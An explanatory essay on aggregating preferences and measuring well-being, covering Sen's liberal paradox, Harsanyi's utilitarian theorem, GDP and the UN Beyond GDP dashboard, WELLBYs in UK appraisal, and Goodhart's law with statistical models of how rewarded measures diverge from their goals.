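Amartya Sen showed that weak Pareto, which few people want to give up, can conflict with individual rights. In his example, a prude and a lewd man have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd man read it. The lewd man would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than leave it unread. If each man decides whether he himself reads it, the lewd man reading it ranks above nobody reading it, and nobody reading it ranks above the prude reading it. But both men prefer the prude reading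 it to the lewd man reading it, so adding weak Pareto makes the ranking a cycle. An institution that protects private choices may therefore have to overrule a unanimous preference.

### Comparing people's well-being

Arrow's methods use only rankings, which leave out how much each person stands to gain or lose. Sen (1999), in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, traces this restriction to Robbins's argument against comparing people's satisfaction. Economists who accepted his argument were left with roughly the information that ballots contain.

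An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia shows how much people's rankings leave out. Peter is very rich and Paul can't afford to eat. Paul favours transferring some of Peter's money to himself, and Peter opposes it. Suppose instead that Paul is the rich one and wants another sports car. Paul still favours the transfer and Peter still opposes it, so a method that uses only their rankings has to treat the two transfers alike.

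Sen extended Arrow's framework by replacing each ranking with numbers that measure how well off a person would be under each option. He found that the numbers don't help unless they are comparable between people. Otherwise, which option has the largest sum depends on the units chosen for each person, as it did for the ministry. Choosing the option with the largest product of gains avoids this problem, but only because it measures each gain from a fallback, which violates Arrow's independence condition.

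If people's scores can be compared, several methods meet all of Arrow's conditions, restated for scores. Maximising the lowest score requires only knowing who is worse off, while maximising the sum requires knowing whether one person gains more than another loses. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, call using such comparisons the most promising way to avoid Arrow's result.

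Grades are an easier way to get some of this information. If each council member rates every building as excellent, good, acceptable or poor, the council can rank the buildings by their median grades without cycles or a dictator. But this works only if the members mean much the same thing by "good". If one member calls nearly everything excellent and another is hard to please, the grades contain little more information than rankings, and a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies.

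### Harsanyi's theorem

John Harsanyi's case for adding up well-being did not rest only on the veil of ignorance. In 1955 he also proved a theorem with three premises. First, each person's ranking of risky options follows expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. Second, the ranking of what is better overall follows it too. Third, an option that is at least as good for everyone is at least as good overall, and it is better overall if it is also better for someone. From these Harsanyi derived

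W = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

where each a is a positive weight and each v is a number based on how one person ranks risks. If Ann likes bananas most and coconuts least, we can set these at 1 and 0. An apple is then worth 0.7 to her if it is exactly as good for her as a 70% chance of a banana and a 30% chance of a coconut.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, use an example to explain why the result is a sum. Ann likes apples and Bob likes strawberries. In one coin toss, heads gives both of them the fruit they like and tails gives both a coconut. In another, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Each person has a 50% chance of the fruit they like in both tosses, so the third premise makes the tosses equally good overall. If the outcome where both get coconuts has a value of zero, half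 the value of pleasing both must equal half the value of pleasing Ann alone plus half the value of pleasing Bob alone. The value of pleasing both is therefore the sum of the values of pleasing each alone.

In the same example, an egalitarian, who thinks inequality is bad in itself, would object that the first toss is better, because the second is certain to leave one person with a coconut while the other has something better. The third premise is also doubtful when people have mistaken beliefs. Two men may both want to fight a duel because each is sure he will win, but their agreement is a poor reason to think the duel is a good idea.

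Sen and the economist John Weymark raise a different objection. They accept the premises but question whether the numbers the theorem adds up measure well-being. As Weymark explains in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), expected utility theory starts from rankings, whereas utilitarianism needs a measure of how much better one outcome is than another. The v numbers fit the way people rank risks, but they might not be proportional to well-being. For example, v could be the square root of well-being, which would make Harsanyi's sum a prioritarian formula.

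The theorem therefore connects how to treat risks to one's own well-being with whether to give priority to the worse off, two questions that people usually treat separately. Someone who thinks it unwise to gamble their own well-being at double or quits has a v that rises more slowly at higher levels. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that, if the premises hold and it makes no difference who has which level of well-being, the same person must also give priority to the worse off.

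Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi by questioning whether there was ever a separate scale of well-being that v could fail to match. A box "twice the size" of another might have twice the height or twice the volume, so the phrase is inexact until someone chooses a meaning. Greaves argues that early utilitarians' talk of amounts of happiness was vague in the same way, so Harsanyi was free to make it precise by using v. She accepts the further criticism that the theorem allows unequal weights. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) instead add assumptions to the theorem until its conclusion has a utilitarian reading.

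Greaves's defence works for an institution that has not yet chosen how to measure well-being. It is less useful to a ministry that asks people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, because the ministry has already chosen a scale, and Harsanyi's theorem does not imply that those ratings match v. The ministry may still have good reasons to add up the ratings, but it can't cite the theorem as a reason.

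### Acting on an incomplete ranking

Arrow and Harsanyi both assumed that each person can rank every pair of options. Suppose a town has inherited enough money for either a hospice or a concert hall, and after much thought a councillor judges neither to be better. The two may still not be equally good. If they were, adding a minibus to the hospice plan would make it better than the concert hall, but the councillor might still judge neither to be better.

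Philosophers call two values incommensurable when no common unit measures both. Ruth Chang argues that options like the hospice and the concert hall can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Others think such options can't be compared at all, or that "better" is too vague to settle the case.

A single councillor who compares options by several values can also run into Arrow's problem, with values in place of voters. Kenneth May suggested in 1954 that people can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A because they favour whichever option wins on more criteria. Susan Hurley replied that Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to moral values, because it requires a method that handles every ranking voters might have, and there is only one way to rank the options by a value such as kindness.

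Incomplete rankings also arise when an institution can compare people's well-being only roughly. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, observed that economists had considered only full comparability and no comparability. Suppose the ministry wants the largest sum, but knows only that one point on the third person's scale is worth between half a point and two and a half points on the others'.

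| Policy | Sum if the third person's points count for 0.5 | Sum if they count for 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 16.5 | 18.5 |
| B | 13.5 | 19.5 |
| C | 11 | 19 |

B is better than C across the whole range, so the ministry can rule out C. It can't rank A against B, but it can defend choosing either, since no other policy is definitely better. Sen illustrated this with Buridan's ass, which starved because it could not decide which of two haystacks was better, even though either was better than starving.

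Institutions that act this way need to remember what they have turned down. If a town swaps the hospice with a minibus for a concert hall, and later swaps the concert hall for a hospice without a minibus, it ends up with something worse than it had at the start, even though neither swap was a mistake by itself. The town can avoid this by refusing any option that is worse than one it has already given up.

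An incomplete ranking is harder to build into a reward. A manager whose bonus depends on a single score will treat the option with the higher score as better, even where the score's designers thought neither was better. The designers could instead pay the same bonus for both options, or leave the choice out of the scheme and ask the manager to justify it.

### Preferences as the wrong input

Edelman and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong thing to combine, because a record of choices mixes people's values with addiction, impulse, fashion and social pressure. The data look the same whether someone puts a career before relationships out of ambition or because of pressure from others.

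They also object that a ranking leaves out people's reasons. Suppose one group ranks free speech above content moderation, and another ranks them the other way round. The rankings alone make this look like a difference of taste. But the first group may care about free speech because it helps people find the truth, and the second may want moderation because abuse drives people out of the discussion. If the groups knew each other's reasons, they could debate them and might find a policy that serves both aims.

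Economists and philosophers who work with preferences have long known about the first problem. Some leave out choices people make under conditions such as addiction. Others use "laundered" preferences, which correct for bias, or ask people which preferences they would like to have. Harsanyi himself counted only the preferences people would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a fit state to choose, and he excluded sadistic ones.

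Edelman and colleagues reply that each of these corrections depends on a judgement from outside the theory. Someone has to decide how much information is enough, or which states of mind disqualify a choice. They are right, but their own proposal, thick models of value, needs similar judgements. These models record what a value is, why someone holds it and how it relates to their other values. Their designers must decide what counts as a value, although they leave people free to choose which values to hold.

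Their most developed example is a method called Moral Graph Elicitation. An AI system interviewed people about how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some began with answers such as "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible". On reflection, they said they cared about whether she could talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged whether moving from one value to another in that situation would make a person wiser, and the researchers combined these judgements into a graph to find the values that people considered wisest.

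In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value had not won. This is good evidence that people accept the method, but weaker evidence that it finds what they really value, since an interviewer who keeps asking for deeper reasons may lead people towards gentler answers. The method also does not avoid the council's problem, because majorities could judge one value wiser than a second, the second wiser than a third, and the third wiser than the first.

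Edelman and colleagues describe their approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few working examples. By contrast, institutions already use preferences to run kidney exchanges and assign pupils to schools. Preferences are probably good enough for choosing a school, since parents have time to think and are ranking the schools their children could attend. They are a worse guide on a social media platform, where the company treats clicks as preferences and also decides what people see.

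## Can the objective be measured?

Even a society that agreed on its objective would need some way to tell whether it was getting closer. The number that governments most often use for this is gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of all the final goods and services that a country produces in a year or a quarter. Statisticians can work it out by adding up spending:

GDP = C + I + G + (X − M)

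where C is household spending, I is investment, G is what the government spends on goods and services, X is exports and M is imports. "Final" means that a loaf counts but the baker's flour doesn't, because the price of the loaf already includes it. A parent who pays a childminder £200 adds £200 to GDP, while a grandmother who looks after the same child for free adds nothing.

GDP grew out of the Great Depression. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (2020), Senator Robert La Follette believed more federal spending would help end the slump, but the government needed better figures to decide where to spend it. In 1932 he asked for a report on national income, the forerunner of GDP. The US Department of Commerce's *National Income, 1929-32* (1934) names Simon Kuznets as the economist in full charge of the work.

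The Center for Global Development's *Beyond GDP* (2026) quotes Kuznets's warning to Congress that a nation's welfare can "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income". Policy Research in Macroeconomics, a think tank, reproduces his examples: a 30% fall in national income doesn't mean that welfare has fallen by 30%, and a country with twice another's income isn't necessarily twice as well off.

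Kuznets also wanted a version that subtracted spending he considered a "dis-service", such as armaments. *The Impolitic Wisdom of Simon Kuznets* quotes the economist Diane Coyle, who explains that he didn't get it because the president would soon want to know how much the economy could produce, and didn't want extra weapons spending to look like a fall in output. Kuznets's version would have come closer to measuring welfare, but someone would have had to decide which spending did people good. GDP is easier to agree on partly because it avoids that decision.

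GDP has still been useful. Governments use it to identify recessions and allocate resources, and its quarterly publication keeps it in the news. The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP's *Counting What Counts* (2026) credits growing output with paying for schools and health systems, and indirectly with longer lives and fewer infant deaths. These are benefits of growth more than of measuring it, but GDP figures can alert a government to a recession within months, so that it can at least respond.

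The same experts describe where GDP is misleading. In Northern America, healthy life expectancy stopped improving in the early 2010s and began to fall before the COVID-19 pandemic, while GDP kept growing. GDP also measures free digital services poorly, and multinational companies can distort it by shifting profits between countries.

### The UN's dashboard

In 2024, UN member states asked for a limited set of indicators to complement GDP, and the Secretary-General appointed an expert group the following year. The group's report, published in May 2026, defines progress as "equitable, inclusive, and sustainable well-being" and proposes 31 indicators under four components.

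| Component | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Foundational principles (5) | Deaths in conflict; discrimination and harassment; violence against women and girls by partners; greenhouse gas emissions; intactness of biodiversity |
| Current well-being (14) | Household disposable income; underuse of labour; time spent on unpaid domestic and care work; healthy life expectancy; low-birthweight babies; children's reading and mathematics; computer skills; homicides; feeling safe when walking alone after dark; life satisfaction; loneliness; satisfaction with public services; fine-particle pollution in cities; safe drinking water |
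| Equity and inclusion (6) | Wealth share of the richest 1%; income inequality; poverty; women's hourly earnings relative to men's; rural people living near an all-season road; overlapping deprivations |
| Sustainability and resilience (6) | Produced capital, such as buildings and machines; young people not in education, work or training; years of life lost to early death; trust in other people; confidence in the civil service; environmental assets, such as land and water |

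The last component is meant to account for future generations, who can't yet answer surveys. A country that fells its forests to build factories may report higher incomes and satisfaction today, but its stock of environmental assets will have shrunk.

A dashboard of this kind shows a government where it is doing badly, and so where to act. It is also fairly cheap to start, because nearly half of the indicators come from the Sustainable Development Goals, which countries already report on. But the data arrive much more slowly than GDP figures. Several indicators are two to four years late, and the figures on partner violence cover only 2018.

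The group admits a more basic weakness. If the air gets cleaner and loneliness rises, a dashboard can't show whether the country is better off overall. The group therefore wants a small number of headline figures to appear alongside GDP, but its members could not agree on any. They offered two illustrations. One adjusts average household income for inequality. A simple way to do this would be to multiply income by

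(1 − G) ÷ (1 − G₀)

where G is the country's Gini index, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 when one person has everything, and G₀ is a fixed reference level. Suppose the reference is 0.36. A country with an average income of $20,000 and a Gini of 0.30 would score about $21,900. A richer but more unequal country, with $22,000 and a Gini of 0.45, would score about $18,900. The group's other illustration makes further deductions when a country does poorly on such things as health or the environment.

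Governments have not settled the matter either. According to the United Nations (2026), more than 160 submissions contributed to a paper that went to member states in September. Some respondents wanted no headline number, some wanted a few, and others wanted a single index. Bizikova, Wagner and Adhikari (2026) had expected the General Assembly to act on the group's recommendations that month. Instead, talks resumed on 10 November under Spain and Malaysia, and the timetable leads to negotiations on a resolution.

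### The price of a year of life satisfaction

Another approach is to ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, which leaves much of the weighing to them. The UK's Office for National Statistics puts this question to a large sample of residents, who answer on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). Each answer already reflects how much health, work or friendship matters to that person, so officials don't have to decide how many homicides are as bad as a given rise in loneliness.

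A wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, is a one-point change in life satisfaction for one person for one year. Half a point for two people for a year also makes one WELLBY. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) values it at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. According to the UK government's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper*, the bottom of the range follows the value the Treasury already placed on a year of healthy life, and the top comes from research on what people would pay to be more satisfied.

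Suppose a council can spend £2.4 million on a befriending service for 500 isolated pensioners, and a randomised trial has found that such a service raises life satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years. The benefit is

500 × 0.2 × 2 = 200 WELLBYs

200 × £13,000 = £2.6 million

so the service is worth slightly more than it costs, before any discounting. At £10,000 per WELLBY, the benefit would be only £2 million and the service would fail the test. The council could avoid putting a price on satisfaction by noting that the service costs £12,000 per WELLBY and looking for something cheaper. However, it would still need a price to decide whether any of the services were worth funding.

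Different ways of measuring a harm can give different values. HM Treasury describes a study of flooding among Anglian Water customers, which compared the life satisfaction of people whose homes had flooded with that of others. Valued in WELLBYs, sewage inside the home cost about £145,000 per property. When researchers instead asked people what they would pay to reduce the risk, the figure was £101,500. Some of the gap may be because the first figure was based on real floods, while the survey asked about a hypothetical one.

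Life satisfaction surveys are a poor way to measure the effects of some policies. HM Treasury notes that a slight improvement in road safety is unlikely to change anyone's answers, even if it saves lives across the country. It is also hard to measure the value people place on a forest they will never visit using these surveys.

### Comparing answers between people

Adding up WELLBYs assumes that going from 3 to 4 on the life satisfaction scale is worth as much as going from 7 to 8, and that a point is worth the same to everybody. HM Treasury acknowledges both assumptions. The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang criticised this kind of reasoning in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019).

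A hypothetical well-being survey covers two villages with two residents each. In the first, both residents answer 6. In the second, one answers 3 and the other 8. The averages are 6 and 5.5, so the first village seems happier. But if the steps near the top of the scale are larger than those near the bottom, true well-being might be the square of the answer. The averages would then be 36 and 36.5, and the second village would be happier. Both versions put the answers in the same order, so the survey alone can't show which is right.

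Bond and Lang showed that, under the statistical models researchers usually apply, stretching the scale can reverse the order of two groups' average well-being unless well-being is equally spread out in both. They reversed standard results in nine areas of happiness research. Their tests also consistently showed that different groups turn feelings into answers in different ways.

Most replies accept the mathematics but doubt that people use the scale so unevenly. In *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik (2020) examined German survey data and found that, for almost every factor they studied, a reversal was either impossible or required an implausibly uneven scale. In *The Scientific Value of Numerical Measures of Human Feelings*, Kaiser and Andrew Oswald (2022) used about 700,000 observations from three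 countries. They found that the lower people rated their feelings, the more likely they were to leave their job, partner or neighbourhood later, and that the relationship was close to a straight line. This is good evidence that the ratings carry real information but weaker evidence that the scale is evenly spaced, since the chance that someone leaves a job need not rise in proportion to their unhappiness.

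Differences in how people use rating scales are harder to dismiss. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (2023), Daniel Benjamin and colleagues asked about 3,350 people calibration questions that had the same objective answer for everyone. People still used the scale differently, in ways that varied with their demographic characteristics. Correcting for this changed some results about well-being but not others.

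Differences in how people use the scale matter more in some comparisons than in others. In the befriending trial, random assignment should put similar numbers of generous and grudging raters in each group, so these differences are unlikely to explain the 0.2-point gain unless the service itself changed what people meant by a 7. They are a bigger problem for a council choosing between pensioners and teenagers, because the two age groups may use the scale differently. The council could reasonably trust a large difference in cost per WELLBY, but not a small one.

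### Stating the weights

Anyone who builds an index has to decide how much each part counts, and small changes in these weights can reverse the result. Suppose two towns have scores out of 100 for health, schooling and air quality. The first has 80, 60 and 40, and the second has 60, 70 and 60. With equal weights, the second town leads by 63.3 to 60. If health counts double, the first leads by 65 to 62.5.

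The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP reviews several ways to weight the components of an index. The UN's Human Development Index weights health, education and income equally, which the group calls transparent but "essentially arbitrary". Statistical methods can derive weights from patterns in the data, but they leave the value judgement implicit. Asking experts or the public makes it explicit, but the answer depends on whom the organisers invite and how they frame the question. Researchers can also estimate weights from people's preferences, for example from how strongly life satisfaction varies with health and income. Good estimates don't yet exist for every component.

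A dashboard shows each measure separately, without weights, so the minister who reads it has to decide how much each one matters. A minister who cuts spending on air quality to pay for hospitals has given health more weight, and the public may never learn how much more. An index at least lets critics see the weights and argue about them, but a high score for health can hide polluted air in its total.

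The obvious compromise is to publish both and to report how the ranking changes under different weights. The UK government's *The Green Book (2026)* (2026), its guide to assessing spending proposals, comes close to this. Analysts first rank the options by a summary figure in pounds. They then present a table that includes effects they couldn't price, along with risks and who gains or loses, because a single figure "is not enough to make a balanced judgement". If they give extra weight to poorer people, they use

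weight = (national median income ÷ group's median income)^1.3

so an extra pound for a group with half the national median income counts as about £2.46. They must show the results with and without these weights. This leaves ministers a lot of discretion, but anyone who reads the table can see what a minister chose to override.

### How measurement affects the aim

In *The Aims of Public Policy Address*, Bueno de Mesquita (2013) argued to new students at the University of Chicago that measurement shapes the aims of policy as well as serving them. "We are utilitarians because we quantify," he said. Analysts can easily add up material costs and benefits, but they find it hard to put numbers on rights, duties or fairness, and in time they come to treat the sum as the definition of good policy. Textbooks on policy analysis, by contrast, tend to treat measurement as a neutral tool that analysts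 use to work out which policy achieves an aim set by politics or ethics.

Bueno de Mesquita gives the example of a seminar on foster care. A researcher had found that removing children from abusive homes did them enough good to justify the cost. Someone objected that he had not counted what the abusive parents would pay to keep their children, and the researcher conceded the point. Bueno de Mesquita would have answered that children have a right not to suffer abuse, whatever their parents would pay.

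Switching from money to life satisfaction wouldn't fix this, because a total in WELLBYs would include the parents' satisfaction too. An analyst would have to exclude it on moral grounds. Bueno de Mesquita thinks quantification allows for such judgements. For instance, a government could maximise total well-being provided that no two people's levels differ by more than 10%.

He also argued that measurement limits which problems officials notice. Reports by the US Environmental Protection Agency often contain two lists of diseases that a pollutant may cause. Diseases on one list have a price and enter the cost-benefit calculation. The others go into an appendix, where they seldom receive further attention. He compared this to a drunk who looks for his keys under a lamppost because the light is better there.

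Discounting can also hide problems. If each year counts for 90% of the one before and a life is valued at $7 million, saving a billion lives in 200 years is worth less than $5 million today. That discount is unusually steep. At 3.5% a year, the same lives would be worth more than $5 trillion, so a more moderate rate would not hide a catastrophe on that scale.

Bueno de Mesquita's evidence is mostly telling anecdotes, and he presents his history of the field as a belief. Utilitarianism is also much older than modern policy analysis. But he explains persuasively why analysts find utilitarianism convenient. He doesn't want them to stop measuring, because with numbers people have to face trade-offs and critics have something definite to dispute.

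The UN's experts have answered part of his complaint. Their dashboard covers inequality and discrimination, and they state that no metric can meaningfully capture torture or forced disappearances. It is harder to avoid favouring what already has data. Data availability was a central consideration when they chose the indicators, and greenhouse gas emissions are the only indicator on the list that measures how countries affect people beyond their borders.

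### What governments changed

Bizikova and colleagues think that national statistical offices can assemble the data for many of these indicators, and that the main difficulty is getting governments to use the indicators in budgets. The UK, New Zealand and Wales have each tried to do this.

The 2018 edition of the Green Book, the UK's rules for assessing policies, made well-being the explicit aim of appraisal, according to Maclennan's *Treasury Green Book and wellbeing* (2018). HM Treasury added the £13,000 figure in 2021. The 2026 edition keeps the WELLBY, and departments must follow the book for significant spending proposals. However, its guidance is for analysts to start from market prices, with well-being surveys as one of several options where those prices are missing, so no department has to maximise WELLBYs. The What Works Centre for Wellbeing, which gathered evidence for officials,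 closed in 2024 after ten years.

New Zealand went further in 2019 by requiring ministers to show how their spending bids would advance five well-being priorities. That year's "Wellbeing Budget" included about NZ$1.9 billion for mental health, but how much of that was due to the framework is unclear, because a government inquiry had already called for a large expansion of mental health services. In 2020 Parliament required governments to set well-being objectives in the budget process and the Treasury to report on well-being at least every four years. The coalition that took office in 2023 dropped the "Wellbeing Budget" label, and in 2025 it proposed repealing those requirements. New Zealand's experience suggests that a law may not protect such a framework from a new government that doesn't want it, although the UN's experts list the country among those where these frameworks have become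 established.

Wales relied more on legal duties than on budgets. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 set seven national goals, required public bodies to adopt objectives that contribute to them, and created a commissioner to advocate for people not yet born. By 2025 the Act was still in force after three changes of First Minister, although all the First Ministers belonged to the same party.

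The best-known decision under the Act came in 2019, when First Minister Mark Drakeford rejected a motorway around Newport that the commissioner had opposed. A planning inspector had recommended building it, but Drakeford thought it too expensive and gave more weight than the inspector had to the damage it would do to protected wetlands. The Act required him to consider future generations but didn't specify how much weight to give them. In the same year, a High Court judge refused to let a challenge to a school closure proceed under the Act because she read its duties as general aspirations that individuals could not enforce.

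## Why do measures go wrong when they are rewarded?

Governments that measure well-being have so far used the figures mainly to inform decisions. A measure is more likely to go wrong once somebody's pay, budget or reputation depends on it. Three writers described this problem in the mid-1970s. People now often treat their claims as a single law, although each made a different point.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Kerr

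In the early 1970s many central banks tried to control inflation by controlling the amount of money in the economy. Money can be counted in several ways, depending on which bank deposits the total includes, and each central bank tended to choose the total that had so far had the most stable relationship with incomes and inflation. By 1975, according to the economist Charles Goodhart's account in *Goodhart's law* (2018), many of these relationships had broken down, and the worst breakdowns seemed to be in the totals that central banks had chosen. He told a conference in Sydney that a statistical relationship "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant this as a joke, based on limited observation, and did not expect anyone to use it seriously.

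*What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that the law is about statistical relationships that are real but depend on the institutions of their time. If a government restricts one kind of deposit, for example, banks can offer customers another kind that the official total leaves out. Goodhart added that authorities who have announced a target want to be seen to meet it, so they may overlook manipulation that they have noticed. The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about British universities in 1997.

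Writing about social programmes in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, the psychologist Donald Campbell (1976) claimed that the more a society relies on a number to make decisions, the more people will corrupt the number, and the more the number will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. The distortion can be worse than the corruption. If police are under pressure to reduce recorded burglaries, officers may record some as lesser offences, which makes the statistics inaccurate. They may also stop investigating crimes that don't count towards the target, which makes policing worse.

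Steven Kerr, a management scholar, described a simpler mistake in a 1975 article on "the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B". He observed that universities hope professors will teach well but reward them almost entirely for research. A count of a professor's papers may be accurate, but it may never have had much to do with teaching. Kerr's universities could have seen this problem in advance, whereas Goodhart's central bankers had good evidence for their measure before they used it.

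### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can diverge from its goal. The four often occur together, and only one involves anyone trying to game the measure.

One reason is selection on noise. Suppose an education ministry looks for its best schools by their exam results, and 80% of the variation in results comes from teaching and 20% from luck, such as an unusually able year group. If a school's results are 20 points above average, its teaching probably accounts for only about 16 of those points, because schools at the top tend to have been lucky as well as good. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. But the top school is still the ministry's best guess, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form of the problem to beat, since ordinary statistics can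 correct for it. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* doubts that Goodhart's original law was about noise, and says that any definition that includes it must be very broad.

Noise may still explain part of Goodhart's own example. The central banks picked whichever money-supply total had looked most stable, and some of that stability was probably luck. The chosen total would then fall short of its past record by more than the others did, but luck would not make it less reliable than they were.

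Extreme values cause a different problem. Suppose a health ministry studies surgeons who perform between 50 and 200 operations a year and finds that those who operate more often get better results. It then gives its contracts to the surgeons with the highest counts, who perform 600 a year and are exhausted. The finding was correct for the surgeons the ministry studied, but the ministry applied it far outside that range. This problem is harder to anticipate than noise because the data don't show where the relationship will change.

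A measure can also fail because the people using it are wrong about what causes what. Suppose children with library cards read better than children without them, and a council decides to send every child a card. Card ownership rises to 100%, but reading doesn't improve, because the children who had cards before were already keen readers when they got them. The council has also lost a useful measure, since it can no longer use card ownership to tell which children are likely to read well.

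The last mechanism is gaming. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) recounts a case from Hanoi in 1902, where French officials who feared plague paid rat catchers for every dead rat. The number of corpses rose rapidly, but there seemed to be as many rats underground as ever. When the corpses became a nuisance, the officials instead offered anyone one cent a tail. People began to see rats without tails in the city, perhaps left alive to breed. Some residents farmed rats for their tails. When the officials ended the scheme, the farmers released their stock and the rat population surged.

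These mechanisms need very different remedies, so it matters which one is at work. Inspectors might have caught Hanoi's rat farmers, but a small trial would have been more useful for the library cards, because inspectors would have found nobody to punish.

### How far to trust the highest scores

The mildest of these mechanisms, noise, can become serious if errors are sometimes very large. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study this with the model

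M = G + ξ

where M is the measure, G is the goal and ξ is the error, which for most of their results has nothing to do with the goal. The correlation between measure and goal, which is 1 when they rise together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, is

ρ = 1 ÷ √(1 + ε²)

where ε is the spread of the errors divided by the spread of the goal. A correlation of 0.9 means that the errors are about half as spread out as the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang then ask what happens to the correlation if someone discards everything except the highest scores. If it falls to around zero, so that chasing still higher scores is useless, they call this the weak form of Goodhart's law. If it becomes negative, so that chasing higher scores is harmful, they call it the strong form.

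When errors follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, there is little to worry about. If the overall correlation is 0.9, it is about 0.54 within the top 1% of scores and 0.36 within the top one in a million. The correlation approaches zero very slowly as the cutoff rises.

The result is different when errors have a heavy tail, meaning that huge errors are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. Suppose an agency scores research proposals whose true worth is between 0 and 1, and funds only those that score at least 10. In one heavy-tailed distribution, errors of at least x average 1.5x. A proposal worth 1 needs an error of at least 9 to be funded, so funded proposals of that worth score 14.5 on average. A worthless proposal needs an error of at least 10, so funded worthless proposals score 15 on average. Among funded proposals, therefore, the worse ones tend to score higher.

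As the agency raises its threshold, the average worth of the proposals it funds increases at first, then falls sharply until the agency does no better than picking at random.

From this case El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb. It can be counterproductive to select a smaller share of candidates than roughly

α = √(1/ρ² − 1)

At a correlation of 0.9, they put the limit at about the top 49%. At 0.99, it is the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995, and few measures of anything important come close to that.

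The rule would exclude most competitive hiring and grant-making, but it assumes that the goal has an upper limit and that the errors are heavy-tailed. If the goal has the heavier tail, as it might where a few discoveries are worth thousands of ordinary ones, the measure becomes more reliable among the highest scores. Even when the errors have the heavier tail, harm can begin well past the rule's limit. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's illustrations, the rule would set the limit at about one in 256, but the harm began only at about one in four million. An agency that doesn't know how its errors are distributed can't apply the rule precisely, but it has good reason to find out how its highest-scoring choices turned out.

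Large errors seem most likely where the thing being scored changes the people it affects. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated an algorithm that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen. They scored 100,000 versions of the algorithm with a measure that underestimated this drift. The correlation between the measure and the goal was 0.8, but the version that scored highest on the measure achieved only 986 on the goal, compared with 56,539 for the best version. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard such a simple simulation as compelling evidence about real platforms, but it shows that a high correlation across all the options is weak evidence that the top-scoring option is good.

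Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the model to errors that depend on the goal. With normal distributions, and a goal that varies more than the error, they find a "benign" form of the law. The correlation among the highest scores still disappears, but the goal keeps rising with the threshold, at a rate that depends on the errors. Suppose the goal has a variance of 4 and the error a variance of 1. If the two are independent, raising a high threshold by one point raises the goal by about 0.8 points. The gain is about 0.71 points if errors tend to be larger where the goal is higher (a covariance of 1), and a full point if they tend to be smaller there (a covariance of −1).

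Majka and El-Mhamdi also give a heavy-tailed example in which the largest errors occur where the goal is lowest, just as schools with the weakest teaching might have the most reason to falsify their results. Pushing the measure drives the goal down to its minimum. Surprisingly, this happens faster when the tail of the errors is lighter, because a huge error is then plausible only where the goal is very low. They conclude that the link between goal and error can matter as much as the size of the errors. They call for research on how common heavy tails are in practice, since without it nobody can say how often the harmful cases arise.

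### Effort on measured and unmeasured tasks

These models describe which options a measure will select from a fixed set, but workers can also change what they do. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that a bonus can do harm even when the measure is accurate and nobody cheats, because it draws effort away from unmeasured tasks.

A small version of their argument needs only a teacher with 10 hours a week to prepare lessons. She spends m hours on skills that the exam tests and u hours on encouraging curiosity, which it doesn't. Pupils need both, so the value to them is m × u. The teacher cares about her pupils, but she also earns a bonus of b for each hour that goes into tested skills. She therefore maximises

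m × u + b × m, where m + u = 10

and the solution is m = 5 + b/2.

| Bonus (b) | Hours on tested skills | Hours on curiosity | Value to pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 4 | 7 | 3 | 21 |
| 8 | 9 | 1 | 9 |

Test results improve with every increase in the bonus, while the value to pupils falls. An official who sees only the results will think the scheme is working and may well raise the bonus again.

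The loss grows with the square of the bonus, so a small bonus does little damage. With b = 1, the value to pupils is 24.75. The effect also depends on what else motivates the teacher. If she cared only about money, any bonus would make her spend all 10 hours on tested skills, and the value to pupils would be zero. Without a bonus, she would have no reason to refuse a request to divide her time equally.

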